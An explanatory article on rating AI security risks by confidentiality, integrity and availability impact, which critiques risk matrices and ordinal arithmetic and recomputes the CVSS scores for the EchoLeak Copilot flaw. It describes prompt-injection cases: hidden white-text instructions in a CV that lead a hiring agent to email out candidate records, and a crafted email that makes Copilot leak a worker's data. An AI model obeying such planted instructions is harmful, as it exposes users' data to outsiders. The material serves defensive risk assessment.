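# Scoring AI security risks by confidentiality, integrity and availability impact, and ranking mitigations by ease of implementation

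## What is scored, and on what scales

Security risk scoring is a method for deciding what to protect first. An organisation that runs an AI system usually knows of more weaknesses than its staff can fix in a year. The security team rates each risk by its potential harm and each protective measure by how easy it is to install, then uses both ratings to prioritise the work. The method predates current AI systems. US federal agencies have rated their information systems by potential harm under a common standard since 2004, and much of the vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security.

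Harm here means the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to it. Integrity means keeping data and behaviour free of unauthorised change. Availability means keeping a system usable when people need it. A company loses confidentiality if a thief copies its payroll file, integrity if someone alters a salary in the file without permission, and availability if nobody can open the file on payday. A control is any measure that lowers the likelihood of an attack or the harm it does, such as a password, a filter or a rule that a human must approve every payment.

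### The three properties in an AI system

An AI system has servers and databases like any other, plus some parts that a typical office system lacks. A model learns from training data and stores what it learns as numbers called weights. The operator writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions. Many systems also look up documents before answering. An agent, meaning an AI system that plans and acts through tools, has permissions to send email or run code. The whole system needs computing capacity. Each part can lose confidentiality, integrity or availability, though some of these failures are much more likely than others.

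| Part of the system | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An outsider recovers patient notes by questioning the model | Someone plants false examples | Someone deletes the data and the team cannot retrain |
| Model weights | A rival copies the file | An attacker alters the weights so that a trigger phrase produces a chosen answer | An attacker destroys the only copy |
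| System prompt | A user coaxes the model into reciting it | An intruder deletes a restriction | The prompt fails to load and the service will not start |
| Retrieved documents | An employee receives an answer drawn from a file she may not see | An outsider adds a page with hidden instructions | The search index goes down |
| Tool permissions | An attacker learns which accounts the agent can reach | Someone grants the agent the right to make payments | Someone revokes access that the agent needs |
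| Computing capacity | Another customer on the same machine reads leftover memory | An intruder changes what the machines run | A flood of requests occupies every processor |

One item's rating can carry over to another. In *SAFE-AI*, a framework from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) describe a model that handles sensitive information. If the model runs locally and does not change during the exposure, the exposure cannot cause it to leak the information later. If the model changes afterwards, for instance through further training, the team has to assume that the weights now contain the information and that someone may extract it with clever questions. The weights then need the same confidentiality rating as the information itself.

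The AI Exchange, a public guide to AI threats and controls from the software security non-profit OWASP, starts with three attacker goals (disclose, deceive and disrupt) and lists six types of impact. Three are losses of confidentiality, affecting training and test data, the model as intellectual property, and user input. One is a loss of integrity in the model's behaviour, and another is a loss of the model's availability. The last covers confidentiality, integrity and availability for the parts of the system that are not specific to AI.

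The distinction between integrity and availability is not always clear in this scheme. OWASP classifies a misbehaving model under integrity if the attacker means to deceive users, and under availability if the attacker means to disrupt normal operations. Vassilev, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead counts incorrect model output as an integrity violation and keeps availability for timely and reliable access to the model. If an attacker makes an invoice-reading model return garbage for every invoice, that is a loss of availability under OWASP's definition but a loss of integrity under Vassilev's. Two assessors can therefore agree about the danger and still score it under different categories, unless their team has chosen a convention beforehand.

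Some harms don't fit well under confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, as the OECD describes it, includes misuse alongside prompt injection and supply-chain attacks. If a stranger uses a public chatbot to write fraud letters, the chatbot may leak no confidential data and stay online, and the victims are outside the organisation. The three ratings will miss this harm unless the team broadens integrity to cover the chatbot's refusal rules.

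### One attack, several losses

Suppose a company uses an agent to sort job applications. The agent reads CVs, looks up candidate records and sends email. An applicant uploads a CV with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the other candidates' records and email them to an outside address. The underlying language model receives its operator's instructions and the CV as one stream of text, and it may follow the hidden instruction. This is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text an AI system reads. If the attack works, the company loses confidentiality because the records are sent to an outsider. It also loses integrity because an outsider has changed what the agent does, and perhaps the records too if the agent can edit them. It loses availability when it switches the agent off to investigate and recruiters go back to reading CVs by hand.

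A flood of long requests affects only availability at first. An attacker sends thousands of requests, each as long as a novel. The model has to process every word, so a single request of 100,000 words takes at least as much computation as a hundred requests of 1,000 words. The queue fills up and ordinary users give up waiting. Whether the attack also harms integrity or confidentiality depends on how the engineers built the system. If an agent runs out of time halfway through changing an address in two databases, the databases no longer match, which is a loss of integrity. If a filter that screens answers for personal data also times out, and the system sends the answers anyway, confidentiality is lost too. A system that withholds answers whenever the filter is down avoids that loss, but the outage lasts longer.

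An attack's score depends on how far the assessor follows its consequences. The flood scores on one property if the assessor counts only direct effects, but on all three if the assessor counts everything that might follow. Under the broader convention, so does almost any attack on a system with enough connections. Either convention is defensible, but the scores for the flood and the CV can't be compared if the assessor uses a different one for each.

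### Impact, likelihood, severity and risk

Impact is how much harm follows if an attack succeeds. A team may score impact separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, or give one score for all three. Likelihood is the probability that someone tries the attack and succeeds within a stated period. The period matters because a 10% chance per week calls for a very different response from a 10% chance per decade.

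Risk depends on the probability of an event in a given period and the loss it would cause. A team with figures for both can multiply them to get an expected loss. A 5% yearly chance of losing $400,000 gives an expected loss of $20,000 a year. Most teams do not have these figures and use words such as "low" and "high" instead.

Severity is narrower than risk. It is the overall rating of a vulnerability under a scoring system, such as the 0-to-10 score of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). If the recruitment agent runs both in a test laboratory with invented applicants and in a live office with 40,000 real ones, the flaw has the same published severity in both places, but the risk in the laboratory is close to nil.

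Some controls lower the likelihood that the attack succeeds, such as stripping invisible text from CVs. Others lower the impact if it does succeed, such as restricting the agent to one candidate's file at a time. The risk that remains is called residual risk, which Kressel and colleagues say an organisation has to accept, transfer or manage by other means, such as insurance.

### FIPS 199 and the highest-value rule

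The US government's common scale for impact is Federal Information Processing Standard 199, or FIPS 199. Ross and Swanson (2004), in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, write that it is meant to categorise systems by an agency's concern for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and by the potential impact of a compromise on the agency's assets and operations. An agency rates each property low, moderate or high. NIST defines low as a limited adverse effect on the organisation's operations, its assets or individuals, moderate as a serious adverse effect, and high as a severe or catastrophic one. The ratings measure only impact, so an agency also needs information about threats and vulnerabilities before it can assess risk.

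Each type of information gets three ratings, in the order confidentiality, integrity, availability. For example, a public timetable might be rated (low, moderate, moderate). If a system holds several types of information, the agency takes the highest rating among them for each property.

Then it combines the three ratings into one. *Determining Impact to Your Assets*, an explainer from the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, assigns this step to a companion standard, FIPS 200. The system's overall rating is the highest of the three, so a single high rating makes the whole system high.

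Reducing the three ratings to the highest one loses a lot of information. Three levels for each of three properties give 27 possible combinations, of which one is low overall, seven are moderate and 19 are high. For example, an assistant that routes calls at an emergency helpline would be rated (low, low, high) for confidentiality, integrity and availability. It holds nothing secret, and a misrouted caller still reaches a trained operator, but nobody gets through if it stops. A hospital agent that reads patient records and sets drug doses would be rated (high, high, high). Both are high-impact systems, but the helpline mostly needs spare capacity and a plain telephone queue to fall back on, while the hospital also needs strict control over who can read or alter anything. A department with ten systems rated high cannot use the overall level to decide which to work on first.

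There is still a decent argument for rounding up, because one kind of loss can lead to another. Kressel and colleagues point out that an attacker who has stolen sensitive data can use it to poison a model's data more effectively, so a breach of confidentiality can lead to a breach of integrity. An agency that relied on its low integrity rating would be unprepared for this. Rounding up also leaves the three separate ratings on record for anyone who wants to consult them.

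### From levels to controls

NIST (2004) describes the FIPS 199 category as the starting point for selecting controls. An agency uses the system's level to choose a baseline, a ready-made list of controls from NIST's catalogue SP 800-53, and then adapts the list to its own circumstances. In SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues largely keep the rating step but change how controls are selected. They mark 100 controls in the catalogue as potentially affected by AI, and they match controls to threats separately for a system's environment, AI platform, models and data. For example, they recommend limiting access and privileges in the surrounding environment to protect against the loss of a model.

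NIST is writing its own adaptations of the catalogue's controls, called overlays, for particular uses of AI. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, to comply with an executive order under which agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has proposed five use cases, including single agents and systems of several agents. The newest document on the project page at that date was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts machine failures. In that outline NIST (2026) planned to finish the series in 2027, resources permitting.

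As a shortcut, NIST assumes in the outline that the AI systems have moderate impact under FIPS 199 and that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place. It plans to revisit this assumption, and should, because neither the helpline nor the hospital would fit it. The list of attacks on which the overlays are based is also changing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft successor to NIST's taxonomy, was published on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. It focuses on attacks on agents.

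Neither SAFE-AI's threat table nor the outline's template for describing a control has a column for effort. A team with too few engineers to implement every relevant control has to get its ease ratings from another source.

### Ordinal and ratio scales

Ease of implementation is a rating of how little money, time, skill and disruption a control demands. Effort is the same scale read in the opposite direction, so "high ease" and "low effort" mean the same thing. (Mixing them up in a spreadsheet is an easy way to put the worst control on top.)

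Most ratings of ease and impact use an ordinal scale, which gives the order of values but not the distances between them. On a menu with chilli labels, "hot" is hotter than "medium", which is hotter than "mild", but the labels don't show whether the two steps are equal or whether "hot" is twice as hot as "mild". The menu's prices are on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and meaningful differences and multiples. A $20 dish costs twice as much as a $10 dish, and a $0 dish is free.

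Low, moderate and high give an order but not the distances between levels. Writing them as 1, 2 and 3 does not supply those distances, so multiplying the numbers can produce a ranking that nobody's judgement supports. The highest-value rule, which takes the highest of the three ratings, needs only an order, so it is valid on an ordinal scale even though it discards information. A sum or an average would separate the helpline from the hospital, which the rule scores the same, but only by assuming distances that the assessors never gave.

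Working days and dollars are on ratio scales, so an estimate of 20 days is ten times an estimate of two days. The 20-day estimate may still be wrong by a factor of three, because a ratio scale permits arithmetic but doesn't make estimates more accurate.

### The basic procedure

Teams vary the details, but the usual sequence has six steps.

1. List the risks. Each entry should describe an event and a loss, such as "a hidden instruction in a CV makes the agent mail out candidate records". Nobody can rate an entry that only reads "prompt injection".
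2. Score the impact of each risk on confidentiality, integrity and availability, using one convention for knock-on effects throughout. The CV attack might get (high, moderate, low).
3. List the controls and note which risks each one affects. Taking away the agent's right to mail outsiders helps against the CV attack and does nothing about a flood of requests.
4. Score the ease of each control. Removing the mail permission may take an engineer an afternoon and still disrupt the recruiters who rely on it, so the rating depends on whose effort counts.
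5. Combine the two scores. Some teams place each pair of risk and control on a grid, with impact along one side and ease along the other. Others turn the labels into numbers and calculate a single priority score.
6. Rank the controls. On a grid, an easy control for a high-impact risk goes first. Whether a hard control for a high-impact risk should come before an easy control for a moderate one is still up to the team.

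In this basic form, the procedure doesn't rate likelihood, so a catastrophe that almost never happens can outrank a less severe problem that happens every week. Many teams therefore add a likelihood rating at step 2. The procedure also doesn't rate how well a control works, so a filter that takes an hour to install and stops one attack in fifty would rank above a redesign that takes a month and stops nearly all of them.

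## Microsoft's severity tables and the arithmetic of ranked labels

A team that doesn't want to write its own rating scales can borrow Microsoft's. In December 2021 Microsoft released an AI security risk assessment, which is still online. In an earlier Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 businesses said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. For the assessment, Microsoft adapted the controls in ISO 27001, an international information security standard, to each stage in the life of an AI system, from collecting data to recovering from an attack.

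The assessment has five severity levels, which depend on the data a system handles and what the organisation uses it for. Despite the name, they are closer to impact ratings, and the assessment rates likelihood separately.

| Level | Criteria that Microsoft suggests |
|---|---|
| Critical | The model handles sensitive personal data, classified data or data under compliance rules; a compromise would do large damage to business operations; physical harm or death is possible; the system supports critical infrastructure such as water or power |
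| High | The model handles sensitive personal data, confidential information or other data the organisation considers critical; a compromise would do large but contained damage; the model serves business-critical applications |
| Medium | Part of the training data is sensitive; a compromise would affect models in production; the application is business-facing but not critical; the model is outside production but holds information about production models |
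| Low | The training data has no use in production; the model is outside production and holds no information about production models |
| Informational | The data is unclassified and comes from a vetted source; the model is outside production |

Some criteria appear at more than one level. Sensitive personal data can justify a rating of either critical or high, and a model outside production can be rated medium, low or informational. Two assessors could therefore apply the criteria correctly and still rate the agent that sorts job applications differently, one as critical and the other as high.

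Microsoft advises organisations to rate each control by the business impact of not implementing it. One of its controls is to verify datasets before use with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A bank would probably rate this critical for the data behind its lending model and low for the data behind an abandoned prototype. The rating also depends on the bank's other controls. If the bank already locks the lending data against edits, skipping the hash check adds little risk, and the same is true of skipping the lock if it already checks hashes. A team that rates each control separately can therefore make the mistake of dropping both. Microsoft partly allows for such dependencies by letting an organisation accept the risk of leaving out a critical control and use a compensating control instead. The assessment has no rating for effort, though Microsoft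 attaches effort labels to controls in other guidance.

### The starter table

To get organisations started, Microsoft rates five types of attack on machine learning.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copies the model by sending it queries | High | Low |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misreads it | High | Medium |
| Inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | Medium | Medium |
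| Inversion | Recovers private details from the training data | Medium | High |
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data or the model | Low | High |

Extraction, inference and inversion compromise confidentiality, while evasion and poisoning compromise integrity. No row covers availability, so a team that copies the table unchanged has no entry for a flood of requests.

Microsoft bases likelihood on how available the model and the attack techniques are to an attacker. That fits the high rating for extraction, which needs little more than the ability to send queries, and the low rating for poisoning, which needs some access to the training process.

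The low impact rating for extraction is harder to accept as a general rule. A clinic that runs a free, publicly available model loses nothing if someone copies it, but a start-up whose only product is a fraud detector could go out of business if a competitor got a working copy. The start-up's customers could also be harmed, because a thief can test fraudulent payments on the copy until one gets through.

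Microsoft suggests that each organisation fill in a similar table by convening security architects, machine learning engineers and members of the AI red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses). These people can judge how hard an attack is, but they may know much less about what a lost contract or a lawsuit would cost, which matters for the impact column. The start-up would benefit from inviting someone from finance or sales.

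### Multiplying the labels

Microsoft leaves its ratings as words. Teams that want a single priority score often turn the words into numbers and multiply likelihood by impact, and this is still common in AI risk work. *CORTEX* (2025), a framework for rating AI systems in operation, multiplies likelihood by impact on scales of 0 to 5, then makes further adjustments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score between 1 and 64, but finds it unclear how the developer arrived at the component scores.

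Here is what multiplication does to Microsoft's five attacks under four numberings of low, medium and high.

| Attack | Both scales 1, 2, 3 | Both scales 1, 2, 5 | Likelihood 1, 2, 3; impact 1, 2, 5 | Likelihood 1, 2, 5; impact 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Evasion | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Inference | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Inversion | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Poisoning | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

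With labels scored 1, 2 and 3, evasion and inversion share first place, inference is third, and extraction and poisoning share last place. If the team scores high as 5 instead of 3, perhaps to make serious risks stand out, extraction and poisoning rise to 5 while inference stays at 4 and falls to last place. This is a rank reversal, a change of order that comes only from the choice of numbers or formula.

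If low, medium and high are given the numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, inference scores *b* × *b*, while extraction and poisoning both score *a* × *c*. Inference therefore ranks above the other two if *b*/*a* is greater than *c*/*b*, that is, if medium is a bigger multiple of low than high is of medium. With 1, 2 and 3 the multiples are 2 and 1.5, so inference ranks higher. With 1, 2 and 5 they are 2 and 2.5, so it ranks lower. With 1, 2 and 4 they are equal and all three attacks tie. The assessors never gave an opinion on these multiples, so the choice of numbers determined where inference ranked.

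*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several ways to number a five-level scale, including 1 to 5, 0 to 4, a doubling series from 1 to 16, and −2 to 2. Krisper warns that multiplying by a zero gives zero, however extreme the other rating is. If low is 0 in Microsoft's table, extraction and poisoning both score 0 and appear to be no risk. A scale centred on zero is worse, because very low times very low (−2 × −2) gives the same 4 as very high times very high.

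The direction of the numbering also affects the ranking. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises a study by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of 30 oil and gas papers, of which 25 gave higher numbers to worse risks and five gave them lower numbers. If a team numbers Microsoft's labels the second way, with high as 1, medium as 2 and low as 3, the smallest product is the most urgent. Evasion and inversion then score 2, extraction and poisoning 3, and inference 4. Inference is last again, although the same three digits put it third when high was 3 and low was 1.

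Adding a factor can also distort the ranking. Microsoft's original table has an exploitability column that matches the likelihood column in every row. A team that multiplies all three columns, with the labels scored 1, 2 and 3, gets 9 for extraction and 3 for poisoning, which were tied before. The extra column adds no information about the five attacks, so including it counts likelihood twice.

If the numbers on each scale are positive and rise from low to high, one attack always ranks above another when it is higher on one scale and at least as high on the other. Evasion therefore outranks extraction and inference, and inversion outranks inference and poisoning, whatever numbers the team chooses. The order within the other six of the ten possible pairs depends on those numbers.

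If the team uses the same numbers for both scales, multiplication determines more of the ranking. Evasion and inversion always tie for first place, extraction and poisoning always tie with each other, and only the position of inference relative to extraction and poisoning depends on the numbers chosen. But using the same numbers means assuming that a step up in likelihood is worth exactly as much as a step up in impact. Without that assumption, either extraction or poisoning can rank higher, as the last two columns of the table show.

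### Cox's case against risk matrices

Many teams skip the multiplication and use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, impact along the other, and a priority in each cell, usually shown as a colour. In the best-known criticism, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) compared these priorities with the quantitative risks behind them. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

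One reason is that very different risks share a cell. In an oil company's matrix whose top category starts at $20 million, a $20 million loss and a $50 billion loss get the same rating. A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one of an ounce five times an hour and another of ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, and the ten-pound leak would get higher priority because each spill is bigger, even though the one-ounce leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much.

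Careful colouring removes some of these errors. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out three conditions that Cox places on a matrix. Every risk in a red cell must have a higher expected loss than every risk in a green one. A small rise in likelihood and impact must not move a risk directly from green to red. Risks with equal expected losses should get the same colour, at least at the extremes, since no grid can meet this condition everywhere.

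For a three-colour, three-by-three matrix, only one colouring meets all three conditions. Any cell with a low rating on either scale is green, the high-high cell is red, and the rest are yellow. The low-likelihood, high-impact cell is green because low likelihood includes probabilities close to zero. On scales from 0 to 1, a risk in that cell with likelihood 0.01 and impact 1 has an expected loss of 0.01. A risk in the lowest cell with 0.3 on both scales has an expected loss of 0.09, so the low-likelihood, high-impact cell can't be red if the lowest cell is green.

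On Cox's grid, extraction and poisoning are green, evasion, inference and inversion are yellow, and nothing is red. This gives the team two groups with no ranking inside either, which is about as much as its labels can support. Even this grouping depends on each scale running in equal steps from zero. If a high impact means a hundred times the loss of a medium one, coloring poisoning green could be a serious mistake.

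The most serious problem arises when likelihood falls as impact rises. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example, in which likelihood equals a fixed number minus impact. Let the fixed number be 0.75, and let a two-by-two matrix divide both scales at 0.5. The matrix rates a risk low if both values are below 0.5 and medium if one is above it.

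A risk with likelihood 0.65 and impact 0.1 is rated medium and has an expected loss of 0.065, while one with likelihood 0.4 and impact 0.35 is rated low but has an expected loss of 0.14. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so a team that prioritized these risks at random would do better than one that followed the matrix.

Microsoft's labels show the same pattern. Extraction combines high likelihood with low impact, and poisoning does the reverse. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. With only five rows and no probabilities, this doesn't prove that the table misranks anything, but it leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose that in a given year extraction has a 60% chance of costing $50,000, inference a 30% chance of costing $300,000, and poisoning a 2% chance of costing $2 million.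 The expected losses are $30,000, $90,000 and $40,000, so inference is the worst. If poisoning would cost $20 million instead, which fits the labels equally well, its expected loss is $400,000 and it is the worst by far.

It is less clear how often this causes trouble in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested for the problem using 12 infections that Canadians could catch from blood transfusions, with frequencies from 1987 to 1996. More severe infections tended to be rarer, and the rank correlation between severity and frequency was also −0.81. The matrix still separated its low and medium risks correctly, although the low category covered a thousandfold range.

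The researchers produced a misranking only by adding four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these were rated medium with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus rated low had an estimated risk of 10. They concluded that Cox's problem was real but limited in their data, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. This is fairly weak reassurance, since the severity figures were also the researchers' own judgements.

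### Do scores improve decisions?

Cox's objections are mostly mathematical. *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (Hubbard and Evans, 2010) extends the criticism from matrices to ordinal scoring in general. Hubbard and Samuelson had already made a practical case against such methods in *Analysis Placebos* (INFORMS, 2009). They distinguish methods that improve outcomes from methods that only make people feel better about their decisions, and argue that organisations rarely check which kind they are using.

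Hubbard and Samuelson cite a study in which teams chose applicants for college admission and the researchers already knew the best answers. Teams that used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular method for weighing criteria against each other, chose no better than the other teams and sometimes worse, but were more satisfied with the result. Hubbard and Samuelson also report on more than a hundred NASA missions. Historical models and Monte Carlo simulations, which run a model many times with randomly drawn inputs, forecast costs, schedules and mission failures better than scientists and engineers did with ordinal scores.

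The NASA comparison is the more relevant one for risk scoring, though it comes from Hubbard's own earlier work. NASA also had a long record of missions to learn from. A company that recently installed its first AI agent has no such record, so its simulation would rely mostly on guesses. Still, this is not evidence that ordinal scores would do better. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published studies showing that risk matrices improve decisions and found none.

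### The defence

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, gives the fullest reply. He accepts Cox's list of limitations and adds some of his own, but thinks that most of them matter only if people use a matrix in isolation. (Talbot helped build software for making risk matrices, so he has a commercial interest too.)

Talbot first argues that a matrix is fast. A workshop can use one to sort a long list of risks into a rough order of priority, and the team doesn't need exact figures to see that some risks deserve attention this month and others can wait. He adds that if a risk is in the top ten, it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth.

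A matrix also gives people from different departments a shared language, and Talbot thinks their discussion is sometimes more useful than the resulting rating. For this to work, he wants each level to have a written definition and every risk description to include an asset, a source, an event and a consequence. "A contractor plants false examples in the training data, so the fraud detector lets certain payments through" would include all four.

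Written definitions also let assessors document the reasons for a rating and check them later. In Talbot's hypothetical example, assessors rate the chance that someone slips on water from a leaking kitchen pipe as unlikely, then raise it to possible after incident reports show more than seven such falls in ten years. The overall risk is still low, but Talbot notes that a plumber would cost very little, so the team should probably fix the pipe anyway. A matrix of likelihood and impact can't show whether a fix is worth its cost, so he recommends a separate comparison of costs and benefits before choosing controls.

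Defenders can also point to better matrix designs, such as Cox's colouring or scales with steps of equal ratio. If each level on both scales means ten times the one below, a team can number the levels 1, 10 and 100 and multiply them as rough estimates of real quantities. Extraction, inference and poisoning then tie at 100, while evasion and inversion get 1,000. But tenfold bands are coarse. BCS's *Risk assessment frames of reference* gives the example of losses of $12,000 and $95,000, which fall into the same band although they could affect a business very differently.

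*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) goes further by deriving weather warnings from probability forecasts in a way that lets forecasters evaluate the warnings afterwards. Such evaluation is easier for a weather service, which sees the outcome within days, than for a security team assessing the risk of a poisoning attack that may never happen.

Finally, Microsoft says its ratings should "help guide risk-based decision making rather than to prescribe activities". The company also didn't multiply its labels, so the reversals above are a criticism of how teams use the table, not of the table itself.

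Much of this defence is convincing, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Jack Jones, who created FAIR, a method for quantifying information risk, is a critic of risk scores. But in FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with “Risk Scores”* he accepts simple ordinal ratings and objects only to doing most kinds of arithmetic with them, including multiplication. Talbot agrees that the numbers in a matrix show only relative order. But he then adds them up and writes that multiplying would give the same functional results, which isn't always true. For example, ratings of 1 and 5 rank above ratings of 2 and 3 when added, but below them when multiplied.

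Talbot's point about third and fourth place is also weaker than it looks, because a team that can afford to address only three of Microsoft's five attacks would fund work on inference under one numbering but not another. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI harms, cites research in which ordinal scales gave reproducible priorities when data were scarce, but two teams can produce the same order and both be wrong. The defence justifies using the scores to sort risks into broad groups and to get people to explain their reasoning, but not treating a 6 as more urgent than a 4 if a different numbering would reverse them.

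### Harms that have no severity rating

Microsoft uses a separate classification, without multiplication, for vulnerabilities in its own AI products. Staff look up the type of vulnerability and its circumstances to find its severity, which is critical, important, moderate or low, though they also consider how easy the flaw is to exploit. In the version online in June 2026, Microsoft rates prompt injection critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the victim clicking anything, and important if the victim has to click something.

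This classification rates the severity of extraction much better. Microsoft rates model theft critical if the model's design or weights are confidential, important if they are in its "general" data class, and low if they are public. It rates inference, working out whether a record was in the training data, as moderate at most. Extraction is therefore more severe than inference for a company with a confidential model, whereas the starter table gives extraction the lower impact. Microsoft's classification has a suitable row for each of the clinic and the start-up.

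The classification also changes over time. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced it in 2023 and included extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability type. The 2026 version doesn't count this as a vulnerability.

Microsoft handles reports of harmful content separately and does not rate their severity. This category includes self-harm, hate speech, election falsehoods, unfair treatment of demographic groups, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff decide only whether a report is in scope for investigation, based on factors such as the depth of the model's response and whether the information was already available.

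Many of these harms can leave confidentiality, integrity and availability intact, as fraud letters written with a public chatbot can. A chatbot that encourages a distressed user to hurt himself is one example. The case is less clear if a chatbot explains a little-known step in making a nerve agent, because information has reached someone who shouldn't have it, but the operator hasn't lost a secret of its own.

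Microsoft also has a content category called information integrity, which covers false or misleading content meant to deceive the public. Security teams use "integrity" in a different sense. A chatbot can write a false story about a polling station while its data and behaviour are as the operator left them.

Broadening integrity to cover refusal rules helps if a user has tricked the model into breaking them, but not if there is no attacker. For example, the recruitment agent might rank older applicants lower because it learned the pattern from past hiring decisions, without anyone having made an unauthorised change.

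A team could add a fourth impact rating for harm to people, which would at least put such cases on the list. It would then have to decide whether a high rating for discrimination matters more than a high rating for stolen model weights, and the labels provide no basis for deciding. Microsoft's 2021 assessment avoids the comparison for the gravest cases by rating a system critical if physical harm or death is a possible outcome, whichever property fails. Discrimination in hiring doesn't meet that test, but the recruitment agent would still be rated critical or high because its CVs contain personal data. A team that went by the reason for the rating would work on protecting the CVs and not on how the agent ranks older applicants.

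## EchoLeak: one AI vulnerability, two severity scores

Microsoft's severity tables involve no calculation, but the company also scores individual vulnerabilities under CVSS, which uses a fixed formula to turn ratings into a number. In June 2025, Microsoft used CVSS 3.1 to score EchoLeak, a flaw in its own AI assistant, at 9.3 out of 10 (critical). A month later, NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it at 7.5 (high) under the same version.

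Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a worker's email, documents and chats to answer questions. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it disclose this material by sending the worker a specially written email, even if the worker didn't click on anything. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak. It is a form of prompt injection, like the hidden text in the CV. Aim Security told SC Media that an attacker could have extracted Outlook email, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chat history.

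According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft confirmed the flaw and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. A post on Norton's user forum, *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, dates the discovery to January 2025 and the fix to May. Microsoft published the flaw on 11 June and said no attacker had exploited it. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities.

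### The two sets of ratings

Each CVSS score comes with a vector string, the coded list of ratings from which anyone can recalculate it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces both official records, and in November 2026 they still disagreed. Both strings begin with `CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N` but end differently:

- Microsoft: `S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N`
- NVD: `S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N`

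The strings differ in two places, scope (S) and integrity (I).

| Rating | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network, 0.85 | Network, 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C) | High, 0.56 | High, 0.56 |
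| Integrity (I) | Low, 0.22 | None, 0 |
| Availability (A) | None, 0 | None, 0 |

The top four rows describe how easily someone can carry out the attack. Microsoft and NVD agree that an attacker can do it over a network, can expect it to work repeatedly, and needs no account and no help from the victim. Each of these is the worst possible rating.

Scope has no weight of its own but determines which version of the formula applies. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, defines scope in terms of security authorities. A security authority, such as an application or an operating system, controls access to a set of resources. Scope is changed if a flaw in a component under one authority can affect resources under another.

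### Recomputing the scores

The calculation has an exploitability part and an impact part, and NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out both. Exploitability is 8.22 times the four weights at the top of the table:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

For impact, the weights are 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high, and the formula combines them as

1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Each additional loss adds a fraction of the gap between the current total and 1. A high confidentiality loss scores 0.56, which leaves a gap of 0.44. A low integrity loss then adds 22% of that gap, or about 0.10, instead of the 0.22 it would add alone. Three high ratings give 0.915. Under the highest-value rule in FIPS 199, a low integrity rating next to a high confidentiality rating would add nothing.

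For NVD's ratings, the steps are:

1. Combined impact is 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56.
2. With scope unchanged, the impact part is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595.
3. Adding exploitability gives 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482.
4. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 7.5.

Microsoft's take a little longer:

1. Combined impact is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.6568.
2. With scope changed, the impact part is 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717. The term with the 15th power subtracts only 0.004 here.
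3. Adding exploitability gives 4.717 + 3.887 = 8.604.
4. A changed scope also multiplies the whole sum by 1.08, which gives 9.293 and rounds up to 9.3.

Changing one rating at a time shows where the gap of 1.8 points comes from.

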